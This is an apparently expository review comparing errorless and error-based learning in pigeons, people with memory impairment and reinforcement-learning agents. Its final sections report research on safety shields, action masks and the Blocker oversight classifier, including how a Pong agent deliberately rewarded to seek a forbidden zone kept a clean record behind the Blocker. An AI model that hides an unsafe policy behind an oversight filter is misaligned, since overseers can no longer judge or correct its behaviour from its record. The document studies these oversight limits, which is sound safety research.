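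*On the Nature of Non-Responding in Discrimination Learning With and Without Errors* (Terrace, 1974) also reports evidence from people. Human subjects who had learned with errors actively held back when S− appeared. They stopped responding and also made a movement in the opposite direction to the rewarded one, which they made only while S− was present.

#### The inhibition gradient

The dispute centred on a test that Terrace published in 1966, which provided the most direct evidence. A stimulus is inhibitory if it suppresses a response that would otherwise occur. If S− is inhibitory, the suppression should be strongest at S− and weaker at stimuli that resemble it less. A graph of pecking against distance from S− should then show a U-shaped curve, called an inhibition gradient, with its lowest point at S−. Researchers usually choose an S+ of a different kind, such as a plain colour when S−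 is a tilted line, so that all the test lines are about equally unlike S+ and any dip in pecking must come from S−.

Terrace found U-shaped gradients in birds that had made errors and flat gradients in birds trained without errors. He took the flat gradients as evidence that S− had no effect on those birds.

Karpicke and Hearst thought the test was at fault. Terrace had run it in extinction, so no peck was rewarded, and his errorless birds hardly pecked at all. Inhibition can only lower the rate of pecking, and a rate close to zero can barely fall, which is known as a floor effect. The invented numbers below show how the same inhibition would look at two levels of pecking.

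| Test stimulus | Pecks a minute that inhibition removes | Result if the bird would otherwise peck 30 times | Result if it would otherwise peck twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S− | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Fairly similar to S− | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Very different from S− | 0 | 30 | 2 |

The gradient in the third column is clear. The one in the last column is almost flat and indistinguishable from that of a bird with no inhibition. In Terrace's test, birds that had learned with errors were evidently still pecking enough for a dip to show.

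Karpicke and Hearst therefore kept their birds pecking during the test by intermittently rewarding pecks at a range of colours. They had first trained the pigeons to peck a white key and leave a red or green one alone. In the test, most of the errorless birds pecked least at the colour they had been trained to leave alone. Karpicke and Hearst concluded that inhibition develops even when the bird makes no errors, and that the decisive factor is a negative correlation between the signal and food. In other words, the bird can learn without pecking that grain does not come while the key is green.

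#### How good is the evidence for inhibition?

A U-shaped gradient alone does not prove active suppression, as Young (1977) explains in *Conditioned Inhibition in an Operant Discrimination as a Function of Component Duration*. B. F. Skinner argued in 1938 that unrewarded responding merely makes a stimulus lose its power to produce a response. This loss could spread to similar stimuli and produce the same U shape, with the lowest point at a stimulus that is only neutral.

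Hearst and two colleagues proposed two stricter tests for inhibition in 1970. In the first, the experimenter lays S− over S+, for example by projecting a line onto a coloured key. The line should reduce pecking if it is inhibitory and make little difference if it is neutral. In the second, the experimenter starts rewarding responses to S− and measures how long the animal takes to learn to respond. Learning should take longer with an inhibitory stimulus than with a neutral one.

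Karpicke and Hearst's procedure comes close to the second of these tests, since they rewarded pecks while measuring the gradient. Skinner's explanation is also less convincing for errorless birds than for others, because it relies on unrewarded pecks and these birds had made hardly any. They may still have learned some other habit during S−, such as turning away, that competed with pecking. But such a habit would also be a learned response to S−, which conflicts with Terrace's claim that S− meant nothing to them.

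Flat gradients are, in any case, poor evidence that inhibition is absent. In a 1971 study that Young describes, Davis trained pigeons to peck a green key but not a vertical line, then laid lines at various angles over the green. Every bird pecked less, so the lines were suppressing the response. Yet only one bird produced a U-shaped gradient, so Terrace's flat gradients could also have come from birds with plenty of inhibition.

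Rilling and colleagues studied the question in 1975 using three generalization procedures. Their pigeons learned, with few errors, to peck a green key and not to peck a vertical or horizontal line. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, reports that the study found inhibition and advises checking for it after errorless teaching.

#### Errors or missing food?

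A stimulus can suppress a response without being unpleasant, as a red traffic light does. So Karpicke and Hearst could be right about inhibition while Terrace was right that only errors make S− unpleasant. Psychologists tested Terrace's claim by giving pigeons an extra key that briefly switched S− off. Every bird in two such studies learned to use it. In one, Terrace's 1971 study, the birds would peck five times for each break from S−.

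If errors make S− unpleasant, then birds that make more errors should take more breaks. In 1973 Rilling, Kramer and Richards trained four groups of pigeons, introducing S− early or late and gradually or abruptly, and counted their errors and breaks. The correlation between the two was 0.06, so differences in errors accounted for less than half of one per cent of the differences in breaks. Terrace also looked for a relationship, did not find one, and suggested that some birds might tolerate frustration better than others. That could be true, but then the theory doesn't clearly predict what any particular bird will do.

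The same year, Rilling and Caplan reported aggression in pigeons during errorless training. Handley and colleagues cite this as evidence that errors cannot be the only cause of such behaviour.

Studies of behavioural contrast also point to missing food. In 1972, Halliday and Boakes, and separately Wilkie, gave pigeons free grain during one of two signals, so that the birds pecked less but did not eat less. Neither experiment found contrast. Terrace had earlier obtained contrast by rewarding birds only if they waited between pecks, intending to slow their pecking without reducing their food. Damron objects that a bird used to pecking quickly would lose rewards until it adjusted, so the experiment did not separate the effect of slower pecking from that of lost food.

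In Damron's own experiment, five groups of five pigeons learned to tell a vertical line from a tilted one. The side effects, including how often the birds escaped from S−, varied in size with how much food the birds lost when S− appeared and how different the two lines were. The groups were small and Damron did not obtain a full peak shift, but the result fits the view that birds come to dislike S− mainly because it means no food.

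Overall, the evidence goes against Terrace's claim that S− stays neutral, though not against everything he reported. Errorless birds did behave differently under drugs, and Grusec found almost no peak shift in them. Errors may well add to whatever effect the absence of food has. But a bird can learn to hold back from S−, and probably come to dislike it, without making the errors Terrace thought necessary.

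### What kind of avoidance the birds learned

The pigeons could learn without errors because green periods passed without grain whether they pecked or not, so they could get the evidence they needed by waiting. Many dangers give no such evidence. An animal that keeps away from a hot surface learns nothing about burns, because it gets burned only if it touches the surface. The pigeon experiments therefore support errorless learning best where a signal predicts the outcome whatever the learner does, and much less where only the forbidden act would reveal the harm.

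Mistakes also had minor consequences. A pigeon wasted one peck, and a chick waited up to five seconds longer for the next red light. None of the birds had to get out of trouble after a mistake, so the experiments do not test recovery. They do show that a nearly error-free training record poorly predicts how well avoidance will last. Two sets of Terrace's pigeons had left green alone equally well during training, but when the grain stopped, only those used to unrewarded pecks at red kept leaving green alone.

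## Errorless and error-based training in people

In 1994 Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson tried errorless training, which Terrace had developed with pigeons, on people with amnesia. Someone with severe amnesia can forget a new event within minutes, so after a mistake they may remember the wrong answer but forget that it was wrong. Healthy adults remember their mistakes better, and they often cope better with unfamiliar tasks if they were allowed to make some mistakes during training.

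### Amnesia and the guessing task

Baddeley and Wilson taught word lists to 16 people with amnesia and to two comparison groups, healthy young adults and healthy older adults. In the guessing version, the experimenter showed the first letters of a word, such as QU, and the participant tried to guess the rest. Many words begin with QU, so most people guessed wrong several times before the experimenter told them the answer. In the errorless version, the experimenter gave the letters and the word together. At the test, participants saw only the letters and tried to recall the word.

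In *Errorless learning and elaborative self-generation in healthy older adults*, Lubinsky, Rich and Anderson (2009) report that all three groups recalled more after errorless learning and that the people with amnesia benefited most. In *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, Page, Wilson and colleagues report that each of the 16 people did better without guessing.

Baddeley and Wilson base their explanation on the difference between explicit and implicit memory. Explicit memory is conscious recollection, such as remembering that you guessed "queen" a minute ago and the experimenter shook her head. Implicit memory affects what a person does without conscious recollection. For example, saying "queen" once makes the word come to mind more easily the next time QU appears, an effect psychologists call priming. Amnesia damages explicit memory and largely spares implicit memory.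 A person with amnesia who guesses "queen" is therefore more likely to say it again, and has no memory of the correction to stop them.

Page and colleagues ran two experiments with a very similar task. They divided people with brain injuries into a severe group, who could recall nothing of a short story after a delay, and a moderate group, who could recall less than half of what they had recalled at first. Each person studied 12 words by guessing and another 12 without guessing, about a week apart, going through each list three times. In both versions, participants wrote down the correct word. The researchers tested half of each list by asking for the first word that came to mind, and the other half by asking for the word the person had written down. The table gives the average number of words correct out of six.

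| Memory loss | Test question | Experiment 1: guessing | Experiment 1: errorless | Experiment 2: guessing | Experiment 2: errorless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | First word that comes to mind | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Severe | Word you wrote down | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Moderate | First word that comes to mind | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Moderate | Word you wrote down | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

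Errorless learning did better in all eight comparisons, clearly in all but the last. The scores after guessing were very low. Page and colleagues also gave similar word beginnings to 20 uninjured people who had never seen the lists, and these people guessed the target words at a rate equal to about 0.5 out of six. The severe group scored barely above that after three rounds of guessing and correction.

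The design slightly favours errorless learning. In the guessing version, if someone guessed the target straight away, the experimenter switched to a different target so that everyone made at least one error. The words that came most readily to mind could therefore be right answers only in the errorless version. Judging by the uninjured people's results, this bias adds at most about half a word out of six. The severe group's advantage from errorless learning was between 1.2 and 1.9 words, so the bias can't explain most of it.

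### Which kind of memory keeps the errors?

In 1998, Hunkin and colleagues proposed a rival account, arguing that errorless learning helps whatever explicit memory a person has left and that implicit memory plays no part in the benefit. Their participants learned words such as ARTIST, either by guessing from AR or by being told the answer. To test implicit memory, the researchers asked for any word that fit a pattern of letters and gaps, such as one with T third and S fifth. To test explicit memory, they gave the letters AR and asked for the word from the lesson. Errorless learning helped only on the explicit memory test.

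Page and colleagues found a flaw in the first one. Someone who had guessed wrongly might have said ARCHES or ARROWS, but neither fits the pattern, so these earlier errors couldn't interfere, however strongly implicit memory had kept them. The test therefore could not have detected the harm that Baddeley and Wilson described.

They also find the rival account hard to make sense of. If explicit memory were good enough to separate right answers from wrong guesses, people would learn just as well by guessing. To produce an errorless advantage, explicit memory would have to bring several candidate words to mind but be too vague for people to tell which were mistakes, which more or less describes implicit memory.

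Their second experiment tested this more directly by asking people which words they had written down. After guessing, the severe group said yes to 78% of the correct words, 9% of entirely new words, and 50% of their own wrong guesses. For the moderate group, the figures were 89%, 11% and 76%. Both groups could recognise familiar words but often couldn't tell whether they had seen a word as an answer or as a mistake.

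In another task, participants rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easy they were to picture, and later said which kind of rating they had given each word. The severe group was right for 46 of 77 words, not reliably better than chance, while uninjured people were right for 112 of 123. Yet the severe group had benefited from errorless learning about as much as the moderate group.

Lubinsky and colleagues tested whether wrong guesses made during lessons came back later in 19 older people with mild memory impairment and 19 with normal memory. Twenty minutes after the lessons, participants completed word beginnings with whatever came to mind, which they were told would help prepare another study. The people with memory impairment were more likely to produce their earlier wrong guesses, as Baddeley and Wilson's account predicts.

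This evidence favours implicit memory as the main source of the harm, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from explicit memory. In Page and colleagues' first experiment, the moderate group seemed to gain slightly more from errorless learning, as Hunkin and colleagues would expect, but in the second it gained slightly less. The groups had 9 to 14 members, too few to show whether such a small difference is real.

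An error can therefore strengthen the wrong response if the learner remembers that response but forgets the correction. A shielded agent faces a similar risk if its training record assigns rewards to proposed actions that the shield blocked.

### From word lists to daily tasks

Rehabilitation clinics adopted errorless methods quickly. In *Errorless learning in the rehabilitation of memory impaired people*, Wilson, Baddeley and colleagues (1994) reported six experiments. The first again compared people with amnesia to young and older adults. Kessels and de Haan (2003) pooled studies covering 192 people with amnesia and found a large advantage for errorless learning over trial and error.

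Much of that early evidence came from word lists and invented names. Results for practical skills are less consistent, as studies of Korsakoff's syndrome show. The syndrome results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. It severely damages memory for new facts and events but leaves people fairly able to learn procedures. Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, review three group studies of errorless learning:

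- Eight patients learned names for faces. They did best with the two errorless methods, but a week later they remembered almost nothing, whichever method they had used.
- Ten patients learned two walking routes through the grounds of a hospital. On one route the experimenter told them each turn, and on the other they guessed until they were right. They learned both equally well, though they made few errors on either, so there was little for errorless teaching to prevent.
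- Sixteen patients learned to do laundry in a washing machine, half of them by each method. The two groups did equally well over eight sessions. After a month without practice, the errorless group did better.

The difference in the laundry study appeared only after the lessons had stopped, which is a reason not to judge a method by performance during training. However, each group had only eight people, and they were tested on the task they had practised.

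#### Planning after brain injury

Some brain injuries affect planning and self-monitoring more than memory. People with these injuries may not notice an error, or may notice it but be unable to change what they do. A standard treatment, goal management training, teaches them to divide a task into steps, keep the goal in mind and check each step. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* (Bertens, Fasotti and colleagues, 2013) describes the design of a trial to test whether the treatment works better when people learn it without making errors.

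Each patient chose two everyday tasks, such as preparing a meal or dealing with the post, and had eight one-hour sessions. In the errorless version, therapists used cue cards, instructions and demonstrations to prevent mistakes, and withdrew the cues once the patient could do the steps without hesitating. In the conventional version, patients worked out the steps themselves, and therapists commented only after an error. Assessors scored films of the tasks without knowing which training each patient had received.

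The team published the results in 2015. Among 67 patients, the errorless group improved more on its chosen tasks, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.74. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Preventing errors may not fully explain the errorless group's better results. According to the protocol, that group practised carrying out its tasks in four of the eight sessions. The conventional group did so in only two or three, and spent more time learning the general method and filling in written plans. The main outcome also measured only performance on the practised tasks, so it doesn't show whether patients could plan a new one.

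#### The dementia trial

The largest comparison is REDALI-DEM, a German trial that Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues (2017) describe in *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia*. The researchers randomly assigned 161 people with mild to moderate dementia, all living at home, to errorless or trial-and-error learning. Each person chose two tasks they could no longer manage alone, such as making a telephone call or writing a shopping list, and had nine one-hour lessons over eight weeks.

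In errorless training, the therapist demonstrated one step at a time, talked the person through it and stepped in at the first sign of a mistake. The therapist could reduce this help from the sixth session on. In trial-and-error training, the therapist gave no help for the first ten minutes unless the person became upset. After that, the therapist asked open questions, then reminded the person of the goal, and gave instructions only if neither worked.

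Raters who did not know the teaching method scored videos of the tasks on a scale of 1 to 7. These are the average scores for the 140 people the researchers could follow up at week 16, the main point of comparison.

| Task and method | Before training | Week 16 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, errorless | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| First task, trial and error | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Second task, errorless | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
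| Second task, trial and error | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Both groups improved, and Voigt-Radloff and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods at any point. The errorless group had larger raw gains because it started lower on both tasks and caught up. But people who happen to score low at first tend to score closer to the average next time, and the difference was not significant when the analysis accounted for starting scores. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for errorless learning in this group, but weaker evidence against a small one.

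The result conflicts with much of the earlier literature. A 2013 review of 26 studies that taught everyday tasks to people with dementia found mostly favourable results for errorless learning, but some of those studies compared it with no treatment, so they can't show whether preventing errors helped. In 2008, Clare and Jones had judged the evidence mixed for mild and moderate dementia and thought that people with severe memory loss might benefit most.

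Voigt-Radloff and colleagues suggest that practical tasks may draw on forms of learning that dementia leaves fairly intact, whether or not the learner makes errors. The two methods were also similar, since both gave people regular, structured practice at home with an attentive therapist, and trial-and-error learners eventually got help.

Neither method made people more independent in daily activities other than the ones they had relearned, such as making a phone call. *Vocational Service Models and Approaches to Improve Job Tenure* reports a trial with 76 veterans with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Adding errorless teaching to a job-support programme did not increase the number of weeks they worked, though few participants found jobs at all.

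### Answers that depend on their cues

A learner can acquire an answer and still have trouble with transfer, which means using it in a different situation. Glisky, Schacter and Tulving (1986), in *Learning and Retention of Computer-Related Vocabulary in Memory-Impaired Patients*, used a method called vanishing cues to teach computer terms to four people with memory impairments. The computer displayed a definition and part of the word. It removed letters over successive trials as the person succeeded, and restored letters when the person failed. The patients learned, but slowly, and their learning was "strongly dependent on first-letter cues".

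The researchers then reworded the definitions. A patient who had learned that a "loop" is a repeated portion of a program might now be asked what you put a program in to make it do the same thing again and again. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) report in *Memory rehabilitation* that people with unimpaired memory produced significantly more of the words without letter cues than the patients did. The patients had apparently tied each answer closely to the wording they had practised.

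Amnesia itself may make learning rigid, so the teaching method may not be the cause of this. In one study that Oudman and colleagues describe, four people with Korsakoff's syndrome became better at identifying incomplete pictures they had seen before, but no better with a new set of equal difficulty. Butters, Glisky and Schacter (1993) noted that the evidence on transfer in amnesia is inconsistent. To find out whether preventing errors limits transfer, researchers need to train similar people with and without errors and then give both groups a new task.

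### Training that invites mistakes

Researchers have made that comparison many times with healthy adults, often using computer software. In error management training, learners get basic information and then explore the program by themselves. The trainer tells them to expect errors and learn from them. Learners in the comparison group usually follow step-by-step instructions that keep them from making errors.

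Keith and Frese combined 24 such studies, with 2,183 participants, in a 2008 meta-analysis. Overall, error management training did moderately better, with a d of 0.44, but the average conceals large differences:

- During training, learners who were making errors did no better than the others, and if anything slightly worse.
- On tests after training, they did better, with a d of 0.56.
- On tasks similar to those in training, their advantage was small, at 0.20.
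- On tasks with a different structure, which required them to adapt what they knew, it was large, at 0.80.

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that the average person trained with errors would score higher than about 58% of the comparison group. With a d of 0.80, the figure is about 79%. A trainer who looked only at performance during the course would see no reason to choose training with errors, even though people trained that way later did much better on new problems.

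These learners explored as well as making mistakes, and exploring is good practice for a new task that comes without instructions. Keith and Frese found that exploration and the encouragement to make errors each contributed, so exploration does not account for the whole effect. The conditions also made it easier to learn from errors. Software users can usually see at once that a command has done the wrong thing and can normally undo it, and healthy adults remember what happened.

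Ownsworth and colleagues tested whether people with severe brain injuries can benefit in the same way. In a randomised trial published in 2017, 54 adults had eight 90-minute sessions, mostly spent preparing meals. Therapists prevented mistakes in the errorless group, while in the error-based group they let mistakes happen and helped people notice and correct them. The main test was a cooking task related to the training but not identical to it.

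After training, the error-based group made about 36 errors on the cooking task and the errorless group about 43. People in the error-based group also had a more accurate view of their own abilities, which matters because the condition often leaves people unaware of what they can no longer do safely. But the groups did not differ significantly on a pencil-and-paper planning test, which was less like the training, and after six months they no longer differed significantly on any measure.

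The trials by Ownsworth and colleagues and by Bertens and colleagues both studied brain-injured adults learning everyday tasks, but their results seem to contradict each other. One possible explanation is that Bertens and colleagues tested the tasks patients had practised, whereas Ownsworth and colleagues tested a new one. This would fit Keith and Frese's pattern, in which errors help most when the task changes. The trials also differed in their patients and in how much help the error-based groups received, which could explain the results instead.

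### Waiting for the prompt

Teachers of children with developmental disabilities often prevent errors with prompts. A teacher might point to the correct picture, say the first sound of a word or guide the child's hand. Prompts can succeed where rewards alone do not. In 1967 Sidman and Stoddard taught children with intellectual disabilities to pick out a circle from a set of ellipses. The researchers first lit only the key with the circle, then gradually brought in the other keys and their ellipses. Seven of the ten children taught this way learned the difference, compared with one of the nine who only received rewards for correct choices.

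The risk is prompt dependence, in which the learner responds correctly after a prompt but otherwise waits or gets it wrong. Waiting can be a sensible choice. Suppose a child answers correctly seven times out of ten alone and every time after a prompt, and the teacher gives the same reward for a correct answer either way. In ten tries, the child earns seven rewards by answering at once and ten by waiting. If the prompt always comes quickly, the child loses almost no time by waiting.

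A child can also become dependent on a prompt by learning about the prompt instead of the task. A child who watches the teacher's finger can choose the right picture every time without comparing the pictures. In 1975, Schreibman tested two kinds of prompt with six autistic children. One was separate from the material, like a pointing finger. The other exaggerated the feature that distinguished the two items and then gradually reduced it to normal. When children could not learn a distinction unaided, they always failed to learn it with the separate prompt and usually succeeded with the exaggerated feature. To follow the exaggerated feature, they had to look at the same feature they would need once the prompt was gone.

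Delaying the prompt is another remedy. In 1971 Touchette worked with three boys with severe intellectual disabilities who already knew to choose a red key. He paired the red light with the correct one of two new shapes, and after each correct response he delayed the light by another half second on the next trial. The boys began to choose the correct shape before the light appeared, and they made few errors. The delay gives the learner time to answer alone, which is also faster than waiting for the prompt. Teachers can strengthen this incentive by rewarding unprompted answers more.

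Teachers also choose how much help to give at first. In most-to-least prompting, they begin with full guidance and reduce it, which prevents most errors. In least-to-most prompting, they let the learner try and add help only as needed. Libby and colleagues compared the two in 2008 by teaching five autistic children to build structures from toy bricks. All five learned with most-to-least prompting. Two did not master the task with least-to-most prompting, but the other three learned faster with it, though they made more errors. When the researchers added a two-second pause before each prompt to most-to-least prompting, children learned almost as fast as with least-to-most prompting and still made few errors.

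Studies like these have only a few participants, each of whom tries several methods, so they can't establish which method is best in general. They do suggest that preventing errors need not make learners dependent on help if they regularly have a chance to act before it arrives.

### What a learner can do with a mistake

Even healthy adults do better without errors on the word-guessing task. To find out why, Hammer, Mohammadi and colleagues (2011), in *Errorless and errorful learning modulated by transcranial direct current stimulation*, passed a weak electric current through the scalps of 18 young volunteers, over the left prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people monitor and control what they retrieve from memory. The form of current used on these 18 volunteers tends to make the brain tissue beneath it less active. Compared with a sham treatment, it worsened memory for words learned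 by guessing and had no detectable effect on memory for words learned without errors.

Hammer and colleagues conclude that after guessing, the brain has to do extra work to keep the wrong words out. Healthy people can usually do this, though with some drawbacks, but people with amnesia largely cannot. The first thing to consider in choosing a method is therefore whether learners will remember which responses were wrong. If they will not, it is better to keep them from making errors.

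The guessing task also makes it unusually hard to learn from errors, because they contain so little information. Someone who guesses WATER and hears that the answer is WATCH learns nothing that would help with the next word, whereas a cook who burns onions by leaving the pan on high heat learns something that applies to other meals. Results from word lists therefore probably underestimate what people can gain from mistakes in tasks with consistent causes and effects.

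People can learn from a mistake only if they find out about it, and some need help with that. Bertens and colleagues wanted to treat patients who often failed to notice their errors, and in their conventional training the therapist was not supposed to point the way to a solution. Ownsworth and colleagues' therapists helped people recognise what had gone wrong. "Trial and error" thus covers quite different amounts of feedback, which may be one reason why it works better than errorless training in some trials and worse in others.

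Learners can come to rely on feedback as a prompt. Oudman and colleagues describe a study in which 11 people with Korsakoff's syndrome practised an unusual arm movement for two days. They learned and retained the movement when they had feedback on their coordination, and learned less when the researchers withheld it. Feedback clearly helped them, but a person who can perform a movement only with feedback still depends on it.

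The choice also depends on how closely the eventual test resembles the training. Age and health complicate it further. *Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* (Yamashita, Shimokawa and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that trial and error produces sturdier and longer-lasting learning in people in their twenties and in early dementia. Errorless methods also differ in how passive the learner is. Lubinsky and colleagues tried a version in which participants worked out the right answer themselves. The experimenter showed the letters BAN and gave the clue "peel", then "fruit" if needed, instead of reading out "banana", and asked participants to answer only when they were sure.

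This kept errors rare and still made people produce the answer, much as Terrace's pigeons practised holding back by themselves. It improved memory more than hearing the word did, both in healthy older adults and in those with memory impairment, but only on tests that provided similar clues, not when participants had to recall the words without clues.

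## What happens when the shield is switched off

The older adults who worked out words from clues remembered them better, but only when the test gave them similar clues. Researchers can check for this kind of reliance in an artificial agent by freezing its trained policy, so that it stops learning, and testing it without the shield. Huang and Ontañón (2020) did this with an action mask, and Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) did it with a shield that predicts collisions in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. In both cases the agents did much worse alone. These are early results from small games, but Yang and colleagues (2025) and Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in simulated agents that had trained with a safety filter.

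### Taking away an action mask

Huang and Ontañón used µRTS, a simplified strategy game on a square grid. The agent earns a point when its worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually the only units it can command are the worker and the base, and the mask stops it from picking any square but those two.

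An invalid choice in this game wastes a step but does no damage, so the experiment tests the agent's dependence on a mask but does not directly test safety.

With the mask on, the agents averaged 40 points on maps of every size. The table shows how the same agents performed without it.

| Map | Squares | Score with mask | Score without mask | Invalid unit choices per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
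| 10 × 10 | 100 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agent did worse on larger maps because they have more wrong squares, and each one adds a small chance of error. The policy network gives every square a score, and training does not directly change a square's score while the mask covers it. Suppose the agent scores its worker's square 3 higher than each masked square, ignoring the base. The softmax then gives the worker's square a weight of e³, or about 20, and each masked square a weight of 1. With 14 masked squares, the agent picks the worker 20 times in 34, or 59% of the time. With 254 masked squares that falls to 7%, and with 574 it falls to 3%.

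The real agents performed better than that. On the 16 × 16 map they chose one of their own units in about 17% of steps, while random choice would do so in less than 1%. The worker moves around, so a square that the mask covers at one step may hold the worker at another. The network can therefore learn to favour whichever square has a worker on it, and some of that preference remains when the mask is removed. Huang and Ontañón emphasise that the agents still did useful work "to some extent".

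They also trained agents without any mask, some with a penalty for each invalid choice. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40 and made almost no invalid choices, while agents that had lost their mask scored 33.5. On the three larger maps, no agent trained without a mask averaged more than one point, whatever the penalty. Penalties stopped most of the invalid choices there, but valid ones were so rare that the agents struggled to find a first reward to learn from. An agent can therefore be badly impaired by losing its mask and still perform far better than one that never had a mask.

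In 2026, Zabounidis and colleagues reported a much steeper fall, though their test is less clean. Their masked agents averaged 45.6 in Craftax with the true mask and −0.9 without it. In MiniHack, where the agent has to cross a row of rooms and open the doors between them, the average fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

These agents still ran with a mask, but the researchers had replaced the true mask with one that the network predicted, and agents trained only with masking had never learned to predict one. Craftax deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that lost nine points of health and achieved nothing would score −0.9. A bad mask that rules out useful actions could cause that, even if the policy would have done tolerably well without a mask. When the researchers also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, the Craftax agent scored 43.2 with its own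 predictions, close to the 43.9 of agents that had never had a mask. That agent had learned which actions were valid, but it still needed a mask to apply what it had learned.

### Snake without a shield

Könighofer and colleagues tested something closer to safety, using a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins if it eats all the apples of its own colour before its opponent finishes, or if it cuts off its opponent and makes it crash. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

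The snake chooses a direction only at crossings. While it travels down a corridor, the shield estimates, for each exit from the next crossing, the risk of a crash within 15 steps after that crossing. The estimate assumes that the snake will make the safest choices afterwards and that the opponent will move according to known probabilities. The shield then blocks every exit whose risk is above a threshold, or allows only the safest one if they are all too risky.

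The researchers trained snakes in four ways. The first had no shield and learned from its crashes. The second had a strict shield, which blocked any exit with a crash risk above 1%. The other two had what the researchers call an informed shield, which also gives the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked exit. One used the strict threshold and the other a lenient threshold of 50%.

The most demanding test used a reward that encouraged reckless play. An apple was worth 10 points, a win 100 and a loss −100. Cutting off the opponent counted as a win, which encouraged the snake to get close. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

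| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on | Wins lost by removing the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four policies looked equally good. The snake never lost by colliding in those games, only when the opponent finished its apples first. When the shield was switched off, the snake that had crashed throughout training did best by a wide margin, and the one whose shield had silently blocked every risky exit did worst.

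The last column roughly measures how much each policy depended on its shield. The learner trained without a shield also gained 43 wins when given one, so learning from crashes had made it safer than the others but not safe. Wins are an imperfect measure of violations, because a snake can also lose by being slow. But the researchers also counted collisions every 10,000 steps during training, and the learner trained without a shield did best by that measure too.

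Luck could plausibly shift any of these counts by 20 or 30 wins, so the gap of 35 between the strict and lenient penalties could be chance. The gap of 94 between no shield and the strict penalties is too large for that. But the counts seem to come from a single trained policy per method. A thousand games measure that policy well, but not how much a second training run would have differed.

### Why a penalty taught less than a crash

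An informed shield gives the agent much more information than an ordinary one. When the snake reaches a crossing, the agent lowers its estimate for every exit the shield blocks, including exits it was not going to take, so it learns that they are bad without entering them. Könighofer and colleagues expected this to help the agent learn a safe policy, and it did somewhat. Once the shield was switched off, the penalised snakes won more games than the snake trained with the ordinary shield.

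They suggest that the informed shield's penalties taught less than real crashes because they arrive too early. A snake that hits its opponent gets −100 for the move that caused the collision, whereas the shield gives −100 for entering a corridor that might lead to a collision many steps later. Nothing bad happens near the penalized choice, so the agent has a hard time working out the reason for the penalty.

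The size of the penalty may add to the difficulty. A 2% risk of losing 100 points is an average loss of two points, but the strict informed shield deducts 100 points for taking that risk and nothing for taking a 0.9% risk. Whether a move is penalized therefore depends on the positions of both snakes and on what the opponent may do next. Such an abrupt cutoff may be harder for a network to learn than the rule that moving into a body ends the game. The lenient shield penalizes too little, because it lets the snake take a 40% risk without any penalty.

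The strict shield also keeps the snake out of most states that are close to a violation, so that snake gets less practice at escaping from a bad corridor than the unshielded snake does.

Penalties worked better for a more cautious snake, which got 30 points for an apple and nothing for cutting off its opponent, and mostly kept its distance. In unshielded games, this snake had clearly fewer collisions after training with the strict informed shield than after training with the ordinary one. It learned little from the lenient penalties, and the snake trained without a shield again did best. The cautious and reckless snakes played on different maps and for different rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made the penalties more effective. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one in deployment.

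### Retiring the human but not the blocker

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their Atari experiments, a trained classifier called the Blocker could take over from the human overseer after about four and a half hours. The Blocker itself had to stay on, and in their scheme it "never stops overseeing the agent".

In Pong, the agent was forbidden to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, to shoot its own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, to lose a life on the first level. An agent with no oversight did the forbidden thing more than ten thousand times in each game. With blocking, agents never did it in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 50.

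An agent's clean record behind the Blocker reveals little about its policy. The researchers had previously trained one Pong agent to seek out the forbidden zone by rewarding it for going there. Behind the Blocker, it never entered the zone, so its record was as clean as that of an agent that had learned to stay away.

#### Forgetting in Pong

For comparison, the researchers removed the blocking from some agents after the human phase but kept penalising catastrophes heavily. These agents soon learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them altogether.

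To find out why, the researchers went back to the blocked Pong agent, which had also received a penalty for each blocked move, and found that it still attempted one about once in 80 games while it was learning. The rate rose to about once in 13 games when the agent always took its top-scoring action, so random exploration was not the cause. After learning stopped, the rate fell to about once in 330 games with random sampling and to zero with the top-scoring action.

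Further training was therefore undoing what the agent had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic move kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to forgetting and headed the passage "Safety requires constant intervention".

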